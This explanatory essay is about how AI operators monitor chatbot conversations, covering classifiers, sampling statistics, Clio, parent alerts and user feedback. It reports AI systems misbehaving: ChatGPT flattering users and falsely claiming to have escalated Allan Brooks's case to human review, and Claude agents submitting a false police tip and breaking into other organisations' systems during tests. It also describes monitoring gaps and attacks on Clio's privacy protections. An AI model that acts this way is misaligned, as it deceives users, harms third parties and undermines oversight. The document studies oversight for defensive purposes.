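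The real base rate for self-harm is much higher than the invented one. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning. Even with a perfect classifier, spending five minutes on each of them would take 2,500 full-time reviewers. For most of these people, the practical safeguard is therefore the model's own reply. OpenAI trains the model to direct them to crisis lines and other professional help but admits that it fails to do so 9% of the time, according to ABC7 News.

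It is unclear how many reviewers OpenAI has. The company calls the team "small", and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to search through millions of messages and cannot keep up with the disturbing material in them. That supports the suspicion that some flagged conversations wait too long, but outsiders can't tell how long without knowing the size of the queue and the typical time between a flag and its first human review.

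About a dozen employees discussed a single account in June 2025, so a backlog also does not explain what happened. If anything, the episode shows how much staff time a difficult case can take. If each employee spent only an hour on it, the account took as much time as 144 routine flags at five minutes each.

### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, parents have been able to link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's and receive alerts from OpenAI in what it calls "limited high-risk situations". The alerts at first covered suicide, self-harm and violent activity. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it would also alert parents when it deactivates a linked teenager's account over violent threats. This is a useful option between banning the account without telling anyone and referring the case to the police, because someone close to the teenager learns that something is wrong. In August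 the company launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17, and extended the alerts to eating disorders.

Common Sense Media, an American group that campaigns for children's safety online, tested the alerts that autumn. Its testers created more than a dozen free accounts with no chat history, gave teenage ages and linked each one to a parent's account before the first conversation. They then played four characters:

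- Amara, 14, who asks for help with a plan to end her life
- Priya, 13, who has a history of self-harm and asks how to cut more deeply
- Vivian, 17, who wants support for eating very little after earlier treatment for an eating disorder
- Elise, 16, who makes herself vomit up to twice a day and hides it from her family

Each conversation ran for a fixed time, from under 5 minutes up to 45, or up to 60 for two of the characters. Varying the length was a sensible way to find when an alert goes out. The testers made the danger plain within the first few exchanges. One, for example, wrote about needing to plan and carry out a suicide.

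None of these accounts produced an alert, although OpenAI aims to send one within an hour. The only alerts came from a separate, much longer test of how ChatGPT responds to mental health crises, which the group ran before and after the launch. Psychiatrists had decided in advance which prompts in that test warranted a crisis resource such as a hotline.

| | New accounts | Long test before launch | Long test after launch |
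|---|---|---|---|
| Accounts | More than a dozen, free | One, paid, age 13 | One, paid, age 13 |
| Length | Under 5 to 60 minutes | Several weeks | Several weeks |
| Prompts that warranted a crisis resource | Explicit disclosures in every conversation | 541 of 990 | 251 of 450 |
| Alerts to the parent | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | No alert | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

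OpenAI replied that the tests did not accurately reflect how its protections work. It told Common Sense Media that a parent's and a teenager's accounts have to be linked for about three hours before alerts can go out. A spokesperson argued that most of the tests may have started and finished before the controls were active, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), the Chinese news site 凤凰网's summary of Reuters reporting.

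This is a good objection to the results from any account linked for less than three hours. Common Sense Media checked its records and found that some accounts had been linked for less time than that and others for longer, and that none had produced a timely alert. The number of accounts linked for longer matters a great deal, because only those were a fair test of an active system. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, writes on the group's behalf that it saw failures "well beyond that window".

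The three-hour delay is also a weakness in the product. OpenAI added it to its help page only after the group had run its tests. Until then, a parent who linked the accounts because their child seemed desperate would reasonably have assumed that the alerts were already on.

Common Sense Media concludes that alerts depend on an accumulated history of sensitive conversations and not on how serious a single message is. That would be worrying, because a teenager who has used ChatGPT for homework for a year and then mentions suicide for the first time has no such history. But the evidence for this explanation is thin, because it comes from two accounts that also differed from the new ones in being paid, having been linked for longer and having received hundreds of prompts. There is much stronger evidence that explicit talk of suicide went on for up to an hour without an alert.

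Even the alerts that arrived were hard to act on. They did not include the time of the conversation, so a parent could not tell whether the danger was an hour or three days old. OpenAI sent no further alerts when the conversations about suicide and eating disorders continued. The group reports that when its testers made similar disclosures to some mental health apps for teenagers, a parent received a phone call within 15 minutes. It accepts that a product as large as ChatGPT may need to work somewhat differently.

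The alerts miss many teenagers. They work only if a parent has linked an account, and a teenager can undo the link at any time. Other teenagers sign up as adults. OpenAI tries to estimate users' ages from their behaviour and move minors into the teen version. To check this, the testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days about puberty, middle-school homework and similar subjects. Some prompts gave the user's age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

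The group rates ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s. Tom Siegel, who led the testing, told NPR, "At this point, we're recommending that teens don't use it" (*ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards*, 2026).

On the day the test results came out, OpenAI reported that teenagers use ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch. It also reported that when ChatGPT suggested a break, nearly half of them paused or ended the chat within five minutes. None of these figures measures whether alerts work. The last is also difficult to interpret without a comparison, because many chats would have ended within five minutes anyway.

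### Privacy

The first argument against wider review is that people tell chatbots private things. The Pulitzer Center reports that one former member of OpenAI's team used to feel that she read people's diaries for a living. In the worked example, reviewers would read messages from 900,000 harmless people a week who believed they were writing in private. Some would be writing crime novels, and others would be working through an ugly thought they never intended to act on.

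Wider review could also make danger harder to detect. If users learn that talking about violence or suicide may bring the police, those who most need to talk may stop, or move to a product that nobody monitors. They would then lose whatever help the chatbot gave them, and the operator would not see the warning signs.

Alerts to parents raise the same difficulty more acutely. Common Sense Media's test character Amara lives with an abusive father, and in one message a tester wrote, "If you contact my dad he will def kill me right now." The group counts the missing alert as a failure, but for a real girl in that position, alerting her father could be the most dangerous response. A system that can only notify the linked parent has no good option. She would need a trained person who could choose another contact, such as a child protection service.

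The chatbot should at least not mislead a teenager about what may happen if she confides in it. In one test, ChatGPT said it would not contact parents, even though the account was linked to a parent's. If an alert had then gone out, the teenager would have disclosed her situation in reliance on a false assurance.

European data protection law supports the demand for openness. The EU's top court ruled in 2025 that the company that collects users' data has the duty to inform them, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026). The article is about contractors who read ordinary chats rather than flagged ones, but a user whose conversation may end up with the police has at least as strong an interest in knowing who reads it.

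These are strong arguments against reading many more conversations, but they are a much weaker defence of what OpenAI did in June 2025. By then its staff had already read the messages and discussed them at length, so most of the intrusion had taken place. The remaining decision was whether to pass on one case, and a looser test for referrals does not require anyone to read more conversations.

Referring a user to the police is still a serious further step, since the police can search a home or detain someone, and an encounter with armed officers can go badly for a person in a mental health crisis. These risks are a reason to have experts assess the case first, send the police only the information they need, and tell them plainly how uncertain the evidence is. OpenAI has adopted expert assessment. Reviewers who can choose only between a ban and a police report will often settle for the ban,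 so it would also help to let them refer a user elsewhere, such as to a regional crisis team, when several reviewers are worried but the user has not described a plan.

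## Reading conversations that no filter flagged

A classifier scores text against the categories its developers gave it, so a conversation that fits none of them gets a low score even if it goes badly. OpenAI's staff could debate the Tumbler Ridge account because a classifier with a category for violence had flagged it. The company's investigators were searching for other things, so they overlooked users who were losing touch with reality.

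Suppose a new law cuts the time tenants have to complain about a deposit from 60 days to 30, but the housing office's bot keeps giving the old deadline. Its answer is polite and on topic, so every filter passes it and the number of flagged conversations stays at zero. The office would also see zero if the bot made no mistakes or if the filters had stopped running.

To find such a fault, someone has to look at conversations that nothing has flagged. Staff can read a sample, or software can summarise many conversations and group them for staff to review.

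### How much a sample can show

Suppose the office's staff read 1,000 conversations chosen at random and find nothing wrong. That is less reassuring than it sounds. If one conversation in 1,000 were faulty, a sample of this size would still contain no fault about 37% of the time. Statisticians usually rule out only the fault rates that would have left the sample clean less than 5% of the time. If *p* is the fault rate and *n* the number of conversations read, the highest rate they cannot rule out is the one for which

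(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For large samples, this gives a *p* of roughly 3/*n*, which is why statisticians call it the "rule of three". After 1,000 clean conversations, the fault rate could still be about 0.3%. At that rate, a bot that holds 100,000 conversations a day would have about 300 faulty ones.

The limit depends on how many conversations staff read and hardly at all on the total. If staff read a thousand conversations out of a billion and find no problems, the limit is still 0.3%, although a problem at that rate would affect far more people.

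| True fault rate | Chance that 1,000 random conversations include a fault | Conversations needed for a 95% chance | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Over 99.9% | 300 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | 3,000 | 250 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 30,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1% | 300,000 | 25,000 hours |

So a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in the sample. One employee would have to read full-time for more than a year to have a good chance of seeing it once.

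These figures assume that readers recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only half, a sample of 1,000 in which they find no faults is compatible with a fault rate of 0.6%. If nobody on the staff knows that the law has changed, readers will miss the outdated deadline however many conversations they read.

Random samples also give little information about small groups. If 1% of the tenants' conversations are in Somali, a sample of 1,000 will include about ten of them, and even if all ten are clean, the fault rate in that language could be as high as 26%. The office could draw a separate sample of 300 Somali conversations, which would lower the limit to 1% if they were all clean, but it would first have to suspect that the fault rate differs by language.

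### Project Lily

OpenAI has people read ordinary conversations on a much larger scale. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) draws on leaked internal documents and real prompts to describe how hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' messages, sometimes whole conversations, and rate and criticise the chatbot's replies.

The documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to flatter and agree, and not to present itself as human. A filter for violence or fraud would miss both faults. A person reading the conversation can notice that a reply praises a terrible business plan, even though every sentence is harmless.

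The contractors do not see usernames. They can see a summary of the user's "memories" above the prompt, and Constantin reports that this sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and where in the world they may live. OpenAI says that a model called Privacy Filter removes personal information first, but warns on the model's page that it can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has limited context. For example, it could miss "I'm the only midwife on the island", which contains no name or number but would identify the writer to anyone who lives there.

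Project Lily exists to improve ChatGPT's answers, not to find people in danger. A contractor who comes across a violent message has to judge ChatGPT's reply to it, and sees no username that would show who wrote the message. The project's hundreds of contractors therefore do not add to the capacity of the small team that reads flagged accounts.

How much the contractors could find depends on how OpenAI selects the conversations. Suppose 500 contractors each read 12 conversations an hour for 40 hours a week. Together they would read 240,000 a week, less than 0.03% of the traffic even if each of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users had only one conversation. A random sample of that size would still include about 24 examples of a fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations. But perhaps 24 different contractors would see them, and each might mark down one odd reply and move on. Someone would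 have to collect the comments and notice that they describe the same fault.

Other companies also use human readers. Anthropic told 404 Media that it reviews conversations to improve its models. According to Constantin, it does so only for users who have opted in, and it removes account identifiers first. This is better for privacy, but the results apply only to those users, who may use Claude differently from everyone else. Google tells Gemini users that humans review some saved chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information its contractors see, but lets them see some of it for personalisation projects.

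Someone who works with the ChatGPT prompts told Cox that users probably would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. When 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users about this, the company replied only after publication, pointing to a help page.

### Clio

Anthropic built Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", to find patterns across conversations without having people read them. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the system in December of that year, compares it to Google Trends, which shows what people search for without showing who searched. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a later paper on Clio's privacy protections, sets out the stages. Applied to the housing office's bot, they would work roughly like this:

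1. A language model reads each conversation and extracts "facets", short descriptions of one aspect, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal information. A tenant's angry account of Mr Hale and the missing €900 becomes "user asks how to recover a deposit".
2. Software compares the descriptions by meaning and puts similar ones into the same cluster.
3. A language model writes a summary of each cluster. Clio removes clusters with too few conversations, for example fewer than 50, or too few users.
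4. Another model, the auditor, grades each summary for privacy from 1 to 5. A summary with names or locations gets a 1, and one with only general details gets a 5.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that staff can open "deposits" and find narrower subjects beneath it.

In the result, staff might find 300 conversations in which tenants had asked the bot to write to their landlords in the office's name. Staff could find these requests without anyone having anticipated them, which is Clio's main advantage over a classifier.

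The developers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects they already knew. It recovered the subjects with 94% accuracy, compared with 5% for random guessing. Artificial conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so Clio may be less accurate on real conversations. The developers also ran it on a million real conversations from the free and Pro versions of Claude.

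Comparing Clio with Anthropic's existing classifiers gives more useful evidence for oversight. Clio found violations that the classifiers had missed when users asked Claude to translate text, and harmless requests that they had wrongly flagged, such as those from job seekers who wanted help with their CVs. Clio also led Anthropic to a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, although each conversation looked innocent on its own.

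Clio's protections also restrict what it can find. If a cluster must contain at least 50 conversations, a fault that affects 1 in 10,000 could form its own cluster in a run of a million, where it would appear about 100 times. In a run of 100,000, it would appear about ten times, and Clio would either drop the cluster or merge the cases into a larger one. An operator with a small product may therefore learn more from reading 1,000 conversations than from clustering every conversation.

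A summary of users' requests also doesn't show whether the answers were right. Every conversation in which a tenant received the outdated deadline would end up in an unremarkable cluster about deposits. Staff could have the model extract the deadline the bot gave in each conversation, and anyone who knew the new law would then see the mistake, but staff would first need a reason to ask about deadlines.

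*CLIOPATRA* attacks the privacy protections to try to extract private information from Clio's output. These protections might be vulnerable because a model told to remove personal details can miss some, and so can the auditor, which is also a model. A minimum of 50 conversations also offers less protection if an attacker uses many accounts to write 49 of them.

Since 2025 Anthropic's public uses of Clio have mainly been for research, including its Economic Index, a series of reports on the work people do with Claude. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes a pilot that involves outsiders in studying how people use its products. The participants are research groups at Stanford and Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Outside researchers may well ask questions that the company's staff have not considered.

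### 133 million exchanges without a classifier

Even a fault that everyone is looking for can go undetected in traffic that the filter doesn't check. Anthropic disclosed such a gap in its risk report of 14 August 2026. In May 2025 it began deploying models with classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where contractors give feedback on Claude (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

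About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations with the model rather than just rate a fixed set of answers. Outside vendors vetted them, and many of those vendors had no screening that could have stopped someone seeking such a weapon.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no flags. If the record had stayed on, they could have noticed that the model was answering requests it should have refused. *AI Agent Security & Supply Chain* (2026) adds that Anthropic's previous risk report, in February, had not covered the contractor platforms.

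Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts to find out what had happened during those eleven months. It used another model, Claude Sonnet 5, to flag harmful biological content in everything the human participants had written.

| Source of the transcripts that Claude Sonnet 5 rated high-risk | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
| Deliberate attempts by contractors to test the model's safeguards | 378 |
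| Other | 62 |
| Total | 1,197 |

Staff checked the 62 by hand and found none in which the model had given an attacker usable help. This is good evidence about those 62, but reading flagged transcripts can reveal only false positives, not how many dangerous conversations Claude Sonnet 5 failed to flag. Even if staff read a random sample of 3,000 unflagged exchanges and found nothing dangerous, the rule of three would still allow a rate of up to 0.1%, or about 133,000 exchanges.

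The table does suggest a much easier way to find the gap itself. Hundreds of these conversations came from testers who were deliberately trying to get dangerous answers, and none produced a flag. Comparing the testers' schedule with the flags that reviewers received would have made the missing flags obvious. An operator can check for such gaps routinely by sending a known violation through every route into the model and confirming that a flag arrives.

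Nothing suggests that this was the only such gap. The blogger thezvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic is right to worry most about similar mistakes elsewhere. He also points out how long these mistakes tend to last and how much traffic they affect before anyone notices.

### A false tip in a test log

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted an invented witness account to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic was running an automated test, outside customer use, in which the model had to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a form for tips about a real killing.

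The model wrote that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that the page contained no description. The test instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting "anything destructive", but they did not rule out submitting forms. Anthropic thinks the model was only producing sample content and was not trying to mislead anyone, but police reading the tip would have had no way of knowing that.

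Anthropic found the tip on 28 September, 72 days later, during a review of old test transcripts. It had begun that review in July after security failures at OpenAI, according to thezvi. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a set of transcripts. Staff found those transcripts, which included a fourth break-in from January, in August while preparing material for METR.

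The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software first searched them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, which left 9.2 million, or about 2%, for Claude to review. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

No human team could have read this much. But the search was for break-ins, and a model filling in a public form isn't breaking in. Anthropic published the result on 9 September, 19 days before it found the false tip.

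Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the review began with the cybersecurity tests and ended with "lower-risk" ones, such as the task with random web pages. Starting with the most dangerous tests was sensible, but it meant that the longest delay fell on tests whose risks people had underestimated. Anthropic could have reduced that delay by reading a few hundred transcripts from every kind of test at the start. Such a sample would probably have missed this particular tip, but if the model was submitting forms on real websites in more than 1% of its runs, 300 transcripts would very likely have shown it.

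Finding the practice earlier might have prevented other incidents. Novaknown, citing press reports, says Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a US State Department form, 19 of them in August. By then the false tip had been in Anthropic's logs for weeks.

Anthropic stopped the test on the day it found the tip but took nine more days to tell the police. The police say they heard on 7 October, while Anthropic says it told them on 8 October, as soon as its technical review was complete. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police had been unaware of the tip until then. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". The harm was small because the police department's spam filter had caught the notification email and nobody had forwarded the tip to investigators, so Anthropic can take no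 credit for that.

The EU AI Act's incident rules would not have covered this test because it did not involve a high-risk system on the EU market. If they had, the nine days would have been within Article 73's usual 15-day limit, and the 72 days before the discovery would not have counted towards it.

Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts its findings into four categories, including the submission of sensitive forms. Bot Mutiny reports that the company has also built tools that blocked all the described cases in its tests. That check is necessary, but the developers already knew those cases when they built the tools. Testing the tools on unintended actions outside the four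 categories would be a better check.

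## User ratings and complaints: two ChatGPT cases from 2025

Users often find out how an answer worked out, while a reviewer reading the stored conversation has to guess. If a housing office's chatbot sends a tenant to a branch that closed last year, she discovers the mistake when she arrives and can quickly report it with a thumbs-down button.

OpenAI uses ratings from users to monitor ChatGPT and has also trained models on them. In April 2025, this training helped make ChatGPT so flattering that the company withdrew the new version within days. About a month later, a Canadian user, Allan Brooks, wrote to OpenAI that ChatGPT had done him serious psychological harm, and the company's support staff sent him advice about his settings.

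### How ratings entered training

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's account of the April episode, describes how the company updates a model already in use. The model first learns from example answers written by people or other models. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

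No user had rated the answers that the model wrote during training, so OpenAI needed a way to predict those ratings. Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to do this. Standard reward models are trained on pairs of answers in which a person has chosen the better one. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down applies to a single answer, so it can show whether a user liked that answer but not whether a franker one would have served them better.

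A modest extra signal can change the outcome, as this example with invented scores shows. Suppose a user says he is leaving his job to sell umbrellas in the desert.

| Reply | Primary score | Predicted rating | Combined score (70% primary, 30% rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Find out first who would buy them." | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 |
| "What a brave and original idea!" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.69 |

The frank reply has a much higher primary score than the flattering one. But when the predicted rating makes up 30% of the total, the flattering reply has the higher total, even though the primary score still has more than twice the weight. At 25%, the frank reply would still have the higher total, so a small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns.

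OpenAI doesn't give the weights of its reward signals but describes a similar effect. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone. The ratings were therefore probably one of several causes, according to what OpenAI calls an early assessment.

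The researcher John Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. A stranger could rate the two umbrella replies more impartially than the man who has just resigned.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) supports this account with a controlled experiment in a live product. Researchers trained models to attract "Love" reactions and randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which received at least a million prompts. A version with a moderate weight on predicted reactions received 9.7% more "Love" reactions than the baseline, and an aggressively trained version received 28% more. Judged by reactions alone, the aggressive version was the best, but it also began to end conversations unnecessarily.

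### Why testing let the update through

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which use prepared prompts to test skills such as maths and coding, as well as chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a launch tracked sycophancy, even though OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour discourage it. Some OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. The safety evaluations, which can block a launch, dealt mostly with malicious users, but sycophancy can also harm users who have no bad intent.

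OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares a new version with the existing one. Staff looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers users preferred, and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new model.

This was weaker evidence than it looked. Training had pushed the model towards answers that earn a thumbs-up, so a good thumbs-up score in the test mainly showed that the training had worked. A flattering answer that the reward model overrated would probably also please the user in the trial. The other measures were more independent of the training, but people can also prefer flattery in a side-by-side comparison.

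OpenAI also has experienced staff spend time with each new model before launch. Some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. Nobody explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, which may well have been the same fault. OpenAI had to decide whether these impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call".

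Lambert thinks the decision was harder than it looks in hindsight. He estimates that a lab checks hundreds of signals before a release, and says researchers naturally trust what they can measure over a gut feeling. Testers' unease is also a poor warning if they feel it about most updates, and OpenAI does not report how often they had doubted a version that turned out fine. But the company could have delayed the update for a few days while the uneasy testers collected examples, since a dozen replies praising terrible ideas would have been much harder to overrule than a feeling.

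### From rollout to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor early use, including user feedback, and conclude by Sunday that something is wrong |
| Late Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts restoring the previous version, which takes about 24 hours |
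| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

OpenAI made the emergency change about two days after the update had reached everyone, and finished the rollback roughly two days after that. In the meantime, the model flattered users and, by OpenAI's own description, also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

Users' reactions helped reveal the fault that their ratings had helped cause. Lambert describes a huge public backlash, and OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals its staff watched that weekend. A thumbs-up for the umbrella reply only adds one to a total, and nobody sees the reply itself. If the user posts a screenshot instead, people who didn't receive the compliment can read the reply and judge it.

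A good average rating can also hide harm to a minority of users. Lambert asks whether the new model might have been far better at most tasks and failed only at personal reflection and debate. If so, the ratings correctly showed that most users were happier, but were a bad basis for launching the model to people who wanted advice about their lives. OpenAI acknowledges that it had not fully recognised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

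OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, to test for sycophancy, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional "alpha" phase in which users could comment on a model before launch. These volunteers will probably give more feedback than the average user, but someone in the middle of a crisis is unlikely to volunteer.

OpenAI also promised to announce even subtle updates. It had not announced this one in advance because it expected it to change little. Announcements make complaints more useful, since a user who knows that the model changed yesterday can connect a strange answer with the new version.

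The problem predated the update. In March 2025, OpenAI's chief executive and other leaders received an influx of puzzling emails from people who described incredible conversations with ChatGPT, according to Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries of the New York Times. These users wrote that it understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Because the emails praised the faulty behavior, a support desk that sorts messages by how angry they are would have ranked them last.

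### The Brooks case

Restoring the old version did not solve the problem either. According to *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), Allan Brooks's ordeal began on 6 May, a week after the rollback. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT led Brooks, a small-business owner from Ontario, to believe he had discovered a revolutionary mathematical theory and that the fate of the world depended on him. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that he had no history of mental illness. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours, or about 14 hours a day. He gave up these beliefs with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

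Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the full transcripts with Brooks's permission. His *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025) describes Brooks's attempt to warn the company. Brooks first told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know about the conversation immediately. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". When Brooks asked whether this was true, it said that his distress had triggered an automatic flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later it described the conversation as "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

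All of this was false. ChatGPT could not start a human review or see whether OpenAI's systems had flagged anything. Even Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims convincing enough to ask the company whether it had added such a function. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

A chatbot that falsely claims to have a complaints procedure is worse than one that doesn't claim to have one, because users who believe the claim have no reason to look for a real procedure. Adler recommends giving the model an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. An operator could also make the claim true by letting the model submit a report when a user asks. Reviewers would have more reports to read, but each would come from a user who wanted a person to read the conversation.

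Brooks did not stop there. He wrote to OpenAI's support team to "formally report a deeply troubling experience", offered full transcripts and warned that others might be less lucky. He explained that ChatGPT had encouraged him to build imaginary weapons and to contact government agencies about security vulnerabilities. After an exchange with an automated screening system, he received these replies:

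1. The first explained how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him.
2. Brooks answered that this was "a serious report of psychological harm" and asked support to pass it to the Trust & Safety or legal team. He received general information about AI errors and a suggestion to give bad answers a thumbs-down.
3. He sent more detail, including files of excerpts, and again received a reply that did not engage with them.

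The suggestion to use the thumbs-down button was particularly unhelpful because the button rates a single answer, and Brooks was reporting the combined effect on him of hundreds of hours of answers.

Adler has some sympathy for OpenAI, because its support staff receive an enormous number of questions and many are not equipped to deal with users in crisis. But staff only needed to notice that Brooks was reporting psychological harm, not asking about his settings, and forward his message to the team he had named. In terms of the coverage formula, a user had recognised the fault and described it clearly to OpenAI, but the first person or program responsible for passing on the report failed to do so.

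If ChatGPT were a high-risk system, a report like this would clearly be part of the performance data that Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers to collect.

### What OpenAI's own classifiers flagged

OpenAI might have found the problem without Brooks's complaint. Phang and colleagues (2025) had studied emotional use of ChatGPT in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being*, a joint project by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. OpenAI publicly released classifiers from this research, and Adler ran them on ChatGPT's messages to Brooks. Landymore reports in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis* that the classifiers found "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of the messages and affirmation of the user's "uniqueness" in more than 90%.

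These figures lack a comparison with ordinary conversations. A chatbot helping someone correct a spreadsheet may agree with nearly everything he writes, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show a delusion. Praise for the user's uniqueness in nine messages out of ten looks like a more promising warning sign, because a conversation about spreadsheets should contain little of it.

Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Landymore writes, more cautiously, that OpenAI either was not using the classifiers or had not said that it was.

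Time spent chatting, a much simpler measure, would also have singled out Brooks, since few people chat for 14 hours a day. The research with MIT included a month-long study of 981 people, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Safety researchers suggested prompting people in very long sessions to take a break. Some colleagues considered the study too small and not rigorous enough, and OpenAI did not take up the idea until months later, after reports of severe harm. It was fair to ask for rigour before drawing conclusions about mental health, but the study's limits were a weaker reason to delay a reminder that users could dismiss with one click.

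OpenAI told Nolan that Brooks had used an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since worked with mental health experts to direct distressed users to professional help, strengthen safeguards on sensitive topics and encourage breaks in long sessions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the MIT lab found a newer model significantly better in simulated mental health crises, though it still responded poorly to feelings of addiction to chatbots. These changes may well prevent some cases like Brooks's, but they don't determine how support staff respond when someone reports one.

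The number of people at risk is uncertain. Santa Clara University's *About Chatbot Psychosis* discusses OpenAI's October 2025 estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 of its 800 million users at the time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* says such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the figures substantially. Adler objects that companies are more inclined to publish findings that make them look good. Brooks is now suing OpenAI.

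### How often users comment, and what it is worth

Most users never write to support, and few click a rating button. Some comment in the conversation itself, with a remark such as "wrong, try again". *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations. Only 38,992 of them, just under 4%, contained such feedback, and much of it was vague.

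The true rate depends heavily on what counts as feedback, and users who ask one question and leave give none. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, read 109 conversations and labelled every user message after the first. In the later stages of long conversations, more than half of the messages contained feedback. They counted rephrased requests and requests for missing information as well as outright criticism, and most of their conversations came from a set that earlier researchers had found to contain feedback.

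Software also misses a lot of feedback. With the best instructions that Liu and colleagues wrote, GPT-4o-mini found only about 36% of the feedback messages in their fully labelled conversations. The 4% figure also comes from automated detection, so it may be too low. An operator who relies on such a tool could believe that users are giving no feedback when they are repeatedly rephrasing their requests.

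Sharma, Zhang and their co-authors interviewed 16 regular users and identified four reasons people comment so little: a lack of common ground with the chatbot, and difficulty verifying its answers, communicating what is wrong and giving enough information. They then built a version of the chat interface with six aids to overcome these barriers. Twenty people used both it and ordinary ChatGPT, and they gave more frequent and better feedback with the aids. The study was small, but it suggests that operators can get more feedback by changing the interface.

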